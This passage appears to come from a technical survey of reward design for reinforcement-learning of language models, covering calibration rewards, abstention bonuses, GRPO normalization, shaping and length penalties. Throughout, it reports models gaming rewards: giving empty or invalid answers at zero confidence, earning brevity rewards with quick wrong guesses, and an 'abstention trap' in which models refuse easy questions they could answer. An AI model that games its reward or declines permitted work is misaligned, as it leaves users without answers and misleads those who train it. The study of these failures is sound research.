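The printed proof has sign errors, but the result is easy to check. A small rise in p turns some wrong answers into right ones. Each of these adds λ to the reward and changes the penalty from S(p, 0) to S(p, 1). The matching change in q has no first-order effect, because q = p was already the best choice. For the Brier score, the penalty increases by 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so λ = 1 is just enough to offset it. For the logarithmic score, the increase is ln((1 − p)/p), which has no upper limit, so no finite λ is enough at every p.

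Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, prove a more general result that gives a quicker test. If the scoring rule is proper, the developer only has to check that, at a stated confidence of practically zero, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. Under the Brier reward, the right answer earns 1 − w and the wrong one earns 0, so w can be at most 1. The logarithmic reward fails this test because the right answer's penalty is unlimited, but a developer can repair it by lowering its weight to about 0.19 and keeping q between 1/203 and 202/203.

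A Brier weight of exactly 1 is safe but gives the model little incentive to improve on hard questions. Raising p from 1% to 2% increases the honest reward, p², by only 0.0003. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, therefore recommend giving correctness more weight than the Brier score. If a correct answer earns 2 instead of 1, the honest reward becomes p + p², and the same improvement adds about 0.01.

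### Training with a confidence reward

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two passages. They removed one or both of these passages from two thirds of the training questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. The calibration error below is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after sorting the answers into ten bins by confidence.

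| Reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Correctness and logarithmic | 59.5% | 0.07 | 53.6% | 0.21 |
| Brier only | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |

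The Brier term lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point and nearly eliminated the calibration error. But that error can be low even if the stated confidence is little help in telling right answers from wrong ones. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and always stated 62.1% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.235. The model trained with the Brier term scored 0.21, and the one trained on correctness alone scored 0.37, so most of the improvement came from matching average confidence to average accuracy. The stated confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones to some extent, since it was higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one about 69% of the time, where chance is 50%.

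In mathematics, the Brier term lowered the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 and left accuracy almost unchanged (72.7%, compared with 72.9% without it). A separate classifier, trained to judge the answers of the correctness-only model, also had a calibration error of 0.10 and was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it requires a second large model.

The last row of the table shows the shortcut most clearly. After the model already trained for correctness was trained further on the Brier score alone, it gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. When Damani and colleagues applied the same reward only to the tokens that analysed and stated the confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0%, because the model could no longer improve its calibration by giving worse answers.

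The logarithmic score did comparable damage in a small artificial task, though not on HotpotQA. The model saw up to five random draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. Its accuracy was 34.4% with the Brier reward and 0% with the logarithmic reward, under which it almost always chose an invalid option at zero confidence. The prompt had offered this option for use when unsure, so the experiment shows that a model will take a shortcut it has been given, but not how readily it would find one without being told.

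Tan and colleagues found the same failure on ordinary datasets with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They also omitted the division by the standard deviation. The table gives accuracy, with each dataset's own split into easy and hard questions:

| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy | HotpotQA with passages removed, easy | HotpotQA with passages removed, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 53.1% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
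| Brier, w = 1 | 31.2% | 51.1% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Brier, w = 2 | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Logarithmic, w = 1 | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Logarithmic, w = 0.19 | 31.4% | 53.3% | 62.7% | 20.9% |

The HotpotQA columns fit the arithmetic well. The two unsafe rewards reduced accuracy proportionally more on hard questions, and the logarithmic one, which has the higher threshold, reduced it more than the other. The other columns fit less well. On hard BigMath problems the shortcut should have been attractive at w = 2, yet accuracy hardly changed. On DeepMath accuracy fell to zero even on easy problems, many of which the model could probably have solved more than half the time. Honest attempts at those would have earned more than the shortcut, so training seems to have pushed the model further towards the shortcut than maximising the reward required. The Brier reward with w = 1 stayed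 within about two points of correctness alone on every dataset.

### Paying for "I don't know"

Abstaining is a cruder way to express doubt. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and "I don't know" earns a bonus b. An answer with probability p of being correct earns p on average, so abstaining is better whenever p is below b. A correctness gate would reduce b to zero, since an abstention is not a correct answer. Any guess with some chance of being right would then earn more on average than abstaining.

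Like the reward for a quick wrong guess, the abstention bonus b is a guaranteed reward for not solving the problem, but the developer intends this one. A wrong answer about a drug dose can do much more harm than no answer, and the size of b reflects how much more.

A common scoring rule gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. If the probability of being correct is p, the expected reward for answering is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is positive only when p is above 0.5. More generally, if the penalty for a wrong answer is λ, the threshold is λ/(1 + λ). With a penalty of 4.5, for example, the threshold is about 0.82.

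Averaging an abstention reward over all thresholds gives a confidence reward. Suppose a user wants an answer only when its probability p of being correct is above a threshold t. The developer can train for this by giving +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining. If the model answers whenever its stated confidence q exceeds t, its average reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is 2q − q² when its answer is correct and −q² when it is wrong. This equals the confidence reward c − (q − c)², where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this connection to derive its training method. The confidence reward thus trains the model for every threshold at once, and the developer can choose one afterwards.

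An abstention reward trains a model on only one confidence threshold. When Damani and colleagues trained a model with b = 0.5 and then asked it how confident it was in its answers, its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31, not much better than the 0.37 of a model rewarded for correctness alone.

### TruthRL

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO and the +1, 0, −1 scheme. They also tried other rewards for abstaining. The table shows results on CRAG, a set of factual questions for which the model also received retrieved documents:

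| Reward for abstaining | Abstaining pays when p is below | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

In the first row, an abstention earns the same reward as a wrong answer, as it would under a gate, and the model stopped abstaining. Raising the reward for abstaining from −1 to 0 halved the wrong answers and reduced correct ones by 3.7 points. Raising it again to 0.5 removed 3.6 points of wrong answers and 6.1 points of correct ones, so about 63% of the answers lost in this step had been right. This is consistent with the thresholds, since the extra abstentions should come from questions with p between 0.5 and 0.75.

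Wei and colleagues conclude that a neutral reward of 0 is best, but they score the models by the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, which also counts an abstention as 0. If an abstention is worth 0.5, the last row scores 51.6 and the neutral row 49.2. The best reward depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user.

The model seems to have learned roughly where its knowledge ends. On a set of difficult questions that almost no method answered correctly, it abstained 84.5% of the time, while the model trained with the −1 reward answered nearly all of them incorrectly. Training on CRAG did not make it overcautious in arithmetic. On GSM8K, it abstained on only 2.7% of problems, and the share it solved rose from 83.0% before training to 84.6% after.

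### When abstaining spreads too far

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes the abstention reward as a direct control over the balance between accuracy and wrong answers. The *TruthRL* results support this, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation weakens the control. In a group with only wrong answers and abstentions, the division cancels the abstention bonus b, just as it cancels w, so a tiny bonus pushes the model toward abstaining as strongly as a large one.

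This is the right direction for a question the model can't answer. But "I don't know" is the same short reply to every question, so a model that learns it on hard questions can easily start using it on easy ones. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, call this the "abstention trap". They trained the same Llama model to answer NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions, from memory:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct minus wrong |
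|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | −16.6 |
| Correctness only | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% | 12.6 |
| +1, 0, −1 | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 23.4 |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.0 |

The last column is the average reward under the +1, 0, −1 scheme. KARL trains on a different reward but still scores higher on this measure than the model trained on the scheme itself. Part of the excess caution must therefore come from how training proceeds, not just from the behavior the scheme rewards most.

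In KARL, a wrong answer earns −1. An abstention also earns −1 if any rollout in the group is correct, but earns +1 if none is. In an initial phase, some questions use a reward based only on correctness, so that the model learns what it can answer before it learns to abstain.

The new rule also lowers the threshold for answering. Suppose seven of eight rollouts attempt an answer and the eighth abstains. The abstention earns +1 only if all seven attempts fail, which has probability (1 − p)⁷, while an attempt would earn +1 with probability p. Abstaining is better only when p is below about 0.2, so KARL favors riskier answers than the usual scheme does.

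*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of each abstention, where p̂ is the share of correct answers among the group's attempts. This encourages abstaining on hard questions and discourages it on easy ones. But the term changes sign at 0.5, where the original scheme already has its threshold, so it mainly strengthens the existing push. TIAR had a better abstention score than the original scheme on 17 of 31 test sets, with one training run each. If the two were equally good, TIAR would still win on at least 17 sets more than a third of the time by chance.

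Che and colleagues produced the trap under controlled conditions. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions on which answering everything lost reward on average. They tested it on 500 easy questions that it answered correctly at least 94% of the time when forced to answer. Within ten training steps, the median probability of attempting these questions fell from practically 1 to below 0.01 in all three runs. The median stayed at 1 when they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, which shows that this signal had caused the model to abstain on the easy ones.

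Such a model has trouble recovering because it rarely produces the answers that would earn a reward. The usual penalty for moving away from the original model also weakens as attempts become rare. The average reward rises from below zero toward zero, so the training curve looks like progress. One run with a 7-billion-parameter model did recover, but only after more than 6,000 steps.

This may explain why the same scheme worked better in *TruthRL* than in the comparison with KARL. With retrieved documents, the untrained Llama model already answered more CRAG questions correctly (48.8%) than incorrectly (43.5%). On NaturalQuestions it gave far more wrong answers than right ones, so early training strongly favored abstaining.

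Raising the penalty for wrong answers can also fail to have the intended effect. Suppose seven of eight rollouts abstain and one gives a wrong answer. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the wrong answer gets an advantage of −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 4.5, and a right answer in its place would get +2.65. When attempts are this rare, GRPO encourages answering whenever p is above 0.5, even if the developer chose a penalty of 4.5 to set the threshold at 0.82.

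Che and colleagues propose instead making the model answer every question during training, rewarding it for correctness and calibrated confidence, and applying the threshold only when people use the model. The model then can't earn reward by abstaining. With correctness weighted at twice the Brier score, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of its answers whose confidence passed the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%.

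But they read that confidence from the model's internal activations, so the result may not apply to confidence that a model writes in its answer. The models trained by Damani and colleagues did write their confidence, but their calibration error on unfamiliar tests was large, at 0.21. A confidence threshold that works on the training questions could let through many more wrong answers on other subjects.

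## Keeping an additive reward safe

A gate would remove the reward for admitting uncertainty, so a developer who wants calibrated answers has to add the two rewards. Other developers add them so that the model can learn from wrong answers, or because a sum is easiest to implement. Several techniques limit what the added term can do, but each works only under certain conditions, and some still reward quick wrong guesses.

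### Progress rewards that cancel

The oldest technique addresses a problem with rewarding progress. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated rider to balance a bicycle and steer it to a goal. In their first experiments, as quoted in Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), they rewarded the rider for driving toward the goal but did not penalize it for driving away. The rider learned to circle the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because part of every lap counted as progress.

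Klassen reduces the problem to a row of four positions leading to a goal. Each move loses 1 and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 for every move toward the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1. The rider gains 1 from each round trip, so riding back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of added reward that avoids this. The designer gives every state x a number Φ(x), its *potential*, and adds the following to the reward for each step:

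F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. They proved that a policy is optimal with this extra reward exactly when it is optimal without it, and that no other kind of added reward guarantees this unless the designer knows more about the task.

With γ = 1, the reason is easy to see. Over a whole episode the added rewards form a telescoping sum:

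[Φ(x₁) − Φ(x₀)] + [Φ(x₂) − Φ(x₁)] + … + [Φ(x_T) − Φ(x_{T−1})] = Φ(x_T) − Φ(x₀)

The potentials between the first and final states cancel. The theorem sets the final state's potential to zero, so the added rewards sum to −Φ(x₀), which depends only on where the episode started. In Klassen's example, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 still add 3 for a step forward but now subtract 3 for a step back. The total reward for a round trip is therefore −2, as it was before the designer added the extra reward.

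Shaping of this kind can speed up learning, because the rider gets useful feedback long before it first reaches the goal. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for several algorithms this shaping produces the same updates as starting with different estimates of how much reward each action will bring. Better initial estimates can save a lot of training without changing what the designer is asking for. This benefit disappears with GRPO and a single reward per rollout, because all rollouts in a group start from the same prompt, so the constant −Φ(x₀) cancels when GRPO subtracts the group mean.

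The theorem therefore can't help a developer who wants short answers. Correct answers of 50 and 2,000 tokens start from the same prompt, so shaping adds the same amount to both and they remain tied. The developer could set the potential of a finished answer to minus its length, but then the sum no longer ends at a potential of zero, and the result is an ordinary length penalty. The theorem covers only rewards that leave the best policies unchanged, and a preference for short or varied answers changes which policies are best.

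### A diversity reward that does not cancel

One language-model method claims the theorem's protection for a diversity reward. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions*, trained models on questions whose answers can depend on a person's role or point of view. Their reward is

δ × accuracy + (1 − δ) × diversity

where the diversity score measures the variety of wording and structure in the answer. They cite Ng and colleagues and state that the diversity term guides learning without changing the optimal policy.

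This is a plain weighted sum, and the diversity score doesn't cancel out over the course of an answer. With δ = 0.9, two correct answers with diversity scores of 0.9 and 0.6 earn 0.99 and 0.96. Accuracy alone would rank them equally, so the added term changes which answers are optimal. The most accurate policy remains optimal only if it is also diverse enough, which depends on the task and on δ.

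Wang and colleagues' second argument conflicts with their first. They point out that GRPO learns nothing from a group with identical rewards, and that the diversity term restores the differences. A potential-based term would have cancelled in those groups. If all the answers in a group are wrong, the restored differences train the model to prefer the most varied wrong answer.

Adding diversity to the reward still did no serious damage in these experiments, but the theorem doesn't explain why. Compared with GRPO trained on accuracy alone, it changed average accuracy over six tests from 72.8% to 72.6% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 74.9% to 76.1% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Average diversity rose by about one point for Qwen and five points for Llama.

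### Process scores that sum to zero

Scores for reasoning steps fit the theorem better, because a developer often values a good step only as a way to reach a correct answer. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, adapted two related techniques to such scores. The simpler one subtracts the average score of the answer's steps from each step:

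new score = old score − mean score of all steps in the answer

The new scores always add up to zero, however long the answer is, so the total reward equals the correctness reward and padding the answer doesn't increase it.

They checked this on about 84,000 recorded answers to 5,750 prompts, in which every step had a label of +1 or −1 and a correct final answer earned 1. For each prompt they found the answers with the highest total reward. The table gives two kinds of ranking error as shares of all the answers:

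| Treatment of step labels | Wrong but ranked top | Correct but not ranked top |
|---|---|---|
| Added up unchanged | 3.2% | 44.8% |
| Differencing, from Gao and colleagues | 13.5% | 0.6% |
| Mean subtracted | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the unchanged labels, about 30% of the top-ranked answers were wrong. Most of the errors in the last column are less worrying, since a correct answer can fail to rank first just because another correct answer has more steps.

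The comparison puts differencing at a disadvantage. Under that method, the step rewards add up to the first step's score, which here is +1 or −1. Since a correct answer is worth only 1, a wrong answer with a good first step receives 1 in total, while a correct answer with a bad first step receives 0. Gao and colleagues gave a reward of 5 for correctness and at most 1 for a step, so a wrong answer could not outscore a correct one this way in their training.

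The zeros in the last row follow from the arithmetic and would appear on any dataset. Forbes and colleagues report no training run, and training could behave differently. Many algorithms credit a step only with rewards that come at or after it, because they assume a step can't affect earlier rewards. Subtracting the mean breaks this assumption, because a late step changes the mean and therefore every earlier score.

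Suppose the first three steps of an answer are all labeled +1. If the last step looks good (+1) but gives a wrong result, its new score is 0 and it earns no correctness reward. If it looks bad (−1) but gives the right result, its new score is −1.5 and its correctness reward is 1, for a total of −0.5. An algorithm that credits the last step with only its own reward would favor the wrong result, although the complete answer earns 0 when wrong and 1 when right. The guarantee covers the total reward for an answer, so the training method has to use that total.

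The second technique, ADOPS, adjusts the step scores only where they would change which answer is best. It lowers a wrong answer's total to just below that of the best correct answer, so a wrong answer may keep almost as much reward as a correct one. The correct answer still earns more if the model can always produce it. But if the model succeeds only one time in ten, a wrong answer that earns nearly the full reward every time has a higher average than trying for the correct one.

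### The case for a very small bonus

A developer who does want to change the optimal policy can try to limit the change to choices among equally correct answers. Xu gives the strongest formal argument for doing this with a small added reward. Suppose two actions are both optimal in some state. For any positive number ε, some new reward function differs from the old one by at most ε everywhere and makes the action the developer prefers strictly better than the other.

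The proof raises the long-run value of the chosen action by ε/(1 + γ), then works backwards to find the rewards that would produce the new values. These rewards differ from the originals by at most ε. A tiny bonus can therefore break a tie between a short correct answer and a long correct one, and if its weight is small enough, it never outweighs correctness.

Xu adds that behaviour may then change abruptly, since the best policy switches completely to the favoured answer. This holds when training finds the exact optimum. Developers often add a reward for randomness, which spreads the policy over several good answers. Xu proves that small changes in reward then cause proportionally small changes in behaviour. If the randomness reward has a strength of 0.1, a bonus of 0.01 makes one of two otherwise equal answers only about 10% more likely than the other. A tie-breaker may therefore need to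 be larger in practice than the proposition suggests.

The more serious gap is prompts that the model cannot solve. In Xu's setting, a policy can choose any sequence of tokens, so if a question has a correct answer, some policy gives it. Wrong answers are therefore never optimal there, and ties between them don't matter. But a real model may have no realistic chance of writing the correct answer. Every policy it can reach then has zero accuracy, so a length penalty alone determines which is best, and the shortest guess gets the highest reward.

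Near-ties cause the same problem. In the running example, if a long attempt succeeds 1% of the time, the quick guess scores higher on average under the sum whenever w is above about 0.013, and this limit keeps falling as questions get harder. HERO's separate reward ranges for right and wrong answers don't remove the limit, because they also rank individual answers rather than policies. Multiplying the small bonus by correctness removes it, and the bonus still breaks ties between correct answers.

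### Normalizing each reward separately

GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes a small added reward harder to control, because it acts on the combined reward. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a method from NVIDIA, normalize each reward separately within the group and add the results afterwards:

A_c = (c − mean(c)) / std(c)

A_s = (s − mean(s)) / std(s)

A = A_c + wA_s

The last step subtracts A's mean and divides by A's standard deviation, both computed over the whole training batch, so that the updates don't grow as the developer adds rewards.

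Normalizing each reward separately is meant to preserve information that GRPO loses by normalizing their sum. Suppose one of two rollouts earns no reward and the other meets either one or both of two goals. GRPO gives them advantages of −1 and +1 in both cases. Separate normalization gives −1 and +1 when the better rollout meets one goal, and −2 and +2 when it meets both.

It also partly fixes the problem with all-wrong groups. When every answer is wrong, A_c is zero and A is w times A_s, so the weight no longer cancels within the group. In the earlier group of four wrong answers, with s = 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, a weight of 0.3 gives the quick guess an advantage of +0.42 before the batch step, compared with +1.41 under standard GRPO. The weight would cancel again only if each group in the batch were either all wrong or all right, because the batch's standard deviation would then be proportional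 to w.

The quick guess still gets a positive advantage, and in mixed groups the method can favour it more than GRPO does. In a group with one correct answer at s = 0.5 and three wrong ones at s = 1, 0.5 and 0, with w = 1, standard GRPO gives the quick guess one third of the correct answer's advantage, while separate normalization gives it nearly half. Separate normalization keeps one reward from outweighing another, but this is a drawback when it strengthens the brevity reward.

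Liu and colleagues tested the method on mathematics with a length reward of 1 for any answer of up to 4,000 tokens and 0 for longer ones. They also tried a gated version that gave this reward only to correct answers. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model after 500 training steps. The AIME 2024 figures are averages over 16 sampled answers to each of 30 problems.

| Training | AIME accuracy | AIME answers over 4,000 tokens | Average accuracy on five tests |
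|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% |
| GRPO, length reward on all answers | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% |
| GDPO, length reward on all answers | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.9% |
| GRPO, length reward gated | 53.3% | 29.2% | 68.3% |
| GDPO, length reward gated | 57.7% | 12.3% | 70.3% |

With GDPO, the gate raised AIME accuracy by 4.6 points, or about one or two more problems solved. One drawback was that the share of answers over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With GRPO, the gate also helped on AIME but didn't change the average over the five tests, and the best result came from using GDPO and the gate together.

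Rewarding wrong answers for staying within the limit did not lead to the nine-token answers that other length rewards produced, probably because an answer of 3,900 tokens earns the same length reward as one of 50. Once every rollout is within the limit, A_s is zero and the pressure to shorten answers stops. In a smaller model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered under GDPO, but under GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

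Without the gate, lowering the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of AIME answers over the limit by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly raised it. Liu and colleagues say the model learns brevity first at almost any weight because it is so much easier than correctness. With the gate, the share rose steadily as the weight fell from 1 to 0.25, so the weight could be used to control how strictly the model kept to the limit.

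Their programming experiment left one reward ungated. A program earned it by running without errors, even if it failed the tests, so a program that does nothing could earn it. Under GDPO, this reward lowered the share of faulty programs on all four test sets, in one case from 13.2% to 2.5%. The average share of tests passed also fell on all four, by between 0.2 and 3.3 points. Under GRPO, the average share of tests passed rose on three of the four. The loss under GDPO is small and may be due to chance, but a loss is what we would expect from adding a reward that wrong answers can earn.

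Omitting the division is not always better, because although the division makes rewarding brevity dangerous in groups where every answer is wrong, it can also help a model learn a small reward that the developer wants. In a tool-use task with five training runs per method, GRPO without the division produced the required format in 0% of test answers, compared with 76.3% for standard GRPO and 80.7% for GDPO. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so format may have been too small a part of the total for the model to learn.

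### Comparing lengths only among correct answers

*Think Dense, Not Long* also separates the two rewards, but it applies the length term only to correct answers. Its method, DDCA, first measures how many standard deviations each correct answer's length is from the mean length of the group's correct answers. The sigmoid function turns this into a score v between 0 and 1, which is high for long answers. The advantage of a correct answer is then

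A = (c − mean c of the other answers) − β × (n/N) × (v − mean v of the other correct answers)

where n of the N answers in the group are correct and β sets the strength of the penalty. A wrong answer gets only the first part, so a quick wrong guess gains nothing. When every answer is wrong, all the advantages are zero.

Suppose four of eight answers are correct, with lengths of 500, 1,000, 1,000 and 1,500 tokens. With β = 0.2, their advantages are +0.61, +0.57, +0.57 and +0.53, and each wrong answer gets −0.57. The length terms of the correct answers sum to zero, so they shift credit from long correct answers to short ones without changing the average advantage of a correct answer. The factor n/N weakens the length penalty on hard questions, where few answers are correct.

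For a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, the average results over four mathematics tests were:

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0% | 6,612 |
| Correctness only | 68.1% | 6,061 |
| GRPO with a linear length penalty | 64.6% | 4,747 |
| DDCA | 68.5% | 4,908 |

DDCA used 19% fewer tokens than training on correctness alone, with no loss of accuracy. The linear penalty reduced accuracy most on GSM8K, the easiest test, where it scored 76.1% with 421 tokens, compared with 85.0% and 1,211 tokens for DDCA. The paper's main explanation, that penalties cut necessary reasoning on hard problems, doesn't fit this pattern well. An explanation based on all-correct groups fits better, because these groups are most common on easy questions and standard GRPO turns any length penalty in them into full-sized updates. DDCA doesn't divide the combined reward by its standard deviation,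 so some of its advantage over the linear penalty may come from that rather than from comparing lengths separately.

An ablation gives more direct evidence about each part. Without the factor n/N, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 26.5% to 21.9%. When the method compared lengths across the whole group instead of only among correct answers, answers were 22% longer on MATH-500 and 16% longer on AIME, while accuracy hardly changed on MATH-500 and fell by 1.1 points on AIME. The paper had argued that including wrong answers makes the length penalty too harsh, but this result suggests that it makes the penalty less effective.

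These AIME differences are again one or two problems out of 30. In a separate test with β from 0.2 to 0.5, AIME accuracy was between 23.1% and 24.9%, below the main result of 26.5%.

### Letting accuracy set the weight

Instead of choosing a weight, a developer can state how much accuracy the model must keep and let training find the weight. In *constrained* training, the model maximizes one quantity subject to a minimum for another. To make answers as brief as possible while keeping average accuracy at or above a floor P₀, the developer trains on

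s + μc

and adjusts the *multiplier* μ after each update:

new μ = max(0, μ + η × (P₀ − current accuracy))

where η sets how fast it moves. The multiplier rises while accuracy is below the floor and falls while it is above. Dividing the reward by μ gives c + s/μ, so at any moment the model is training on an ordinary sum with w = 1/μ. A wrong answer still earns the secondary reward, but its weight shrinks when accuracy suffers.

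Su and Cardie's adaptive length penalty and ACOER's adaptive weight are similar methods that adjust the weight on length directly in response to accuracy. Su and Cardie's model collapsed when they adjusted the weight too slowly, so a multiplier has to change faster than the policy can deteriorate.

The multiplier also has to be able to affect the updates. Standard GRPO cancels the weight in groups where every answer is wrong, so the multiplier has no effect there until it shrinks the secondary reward almost to zero. Normalizing the rewards separately, or not dividing by the group's standard deviation, restores its effect.

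Sometimes no weight produces the accuracy that the developer asked for. In Apple's experiment, the slow policy solved 75.5% of GSM8K problems and the fast one solved 35.2%. Under a sum, the two would earn the same reward when the weight on speed was about 2.9. The simple rule in between solved 46.9%, but at every weight it would earn less than at least one of the other two. If the developer required at least 60% accuracy, a multiplier might therefore swing between the slow policy and the fast one without settling.

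A floor on average accuracy also doesn't restrict which questions the model can give up on. If a quarter of the questions are hard, and the model solves 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, its average accuracy is 70%. If it guessed on every hard question and got them all wrong, it would still score 67.5%.

Constrained training even favors this trade. Suppose the model answers 90% of easy questions correctly using 500 tokens each, and 10% of hard ones using 4,000, while a 50-token guess is always wrong. Guessing on a hard question saves 3,950 tokens and loses 0.1 correct answers on average. Guessing on an easy one saves 450 tokens and loses 0.9. Giving up the easy question loses about 80 times as much accuracy per token saved, so the model should abandon the hard questions first. That may suit a service that pays for every token. A developer who is training the model to solve hard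 questions needs a separate accuracy floor for them, or a length reward given only for correct answers.
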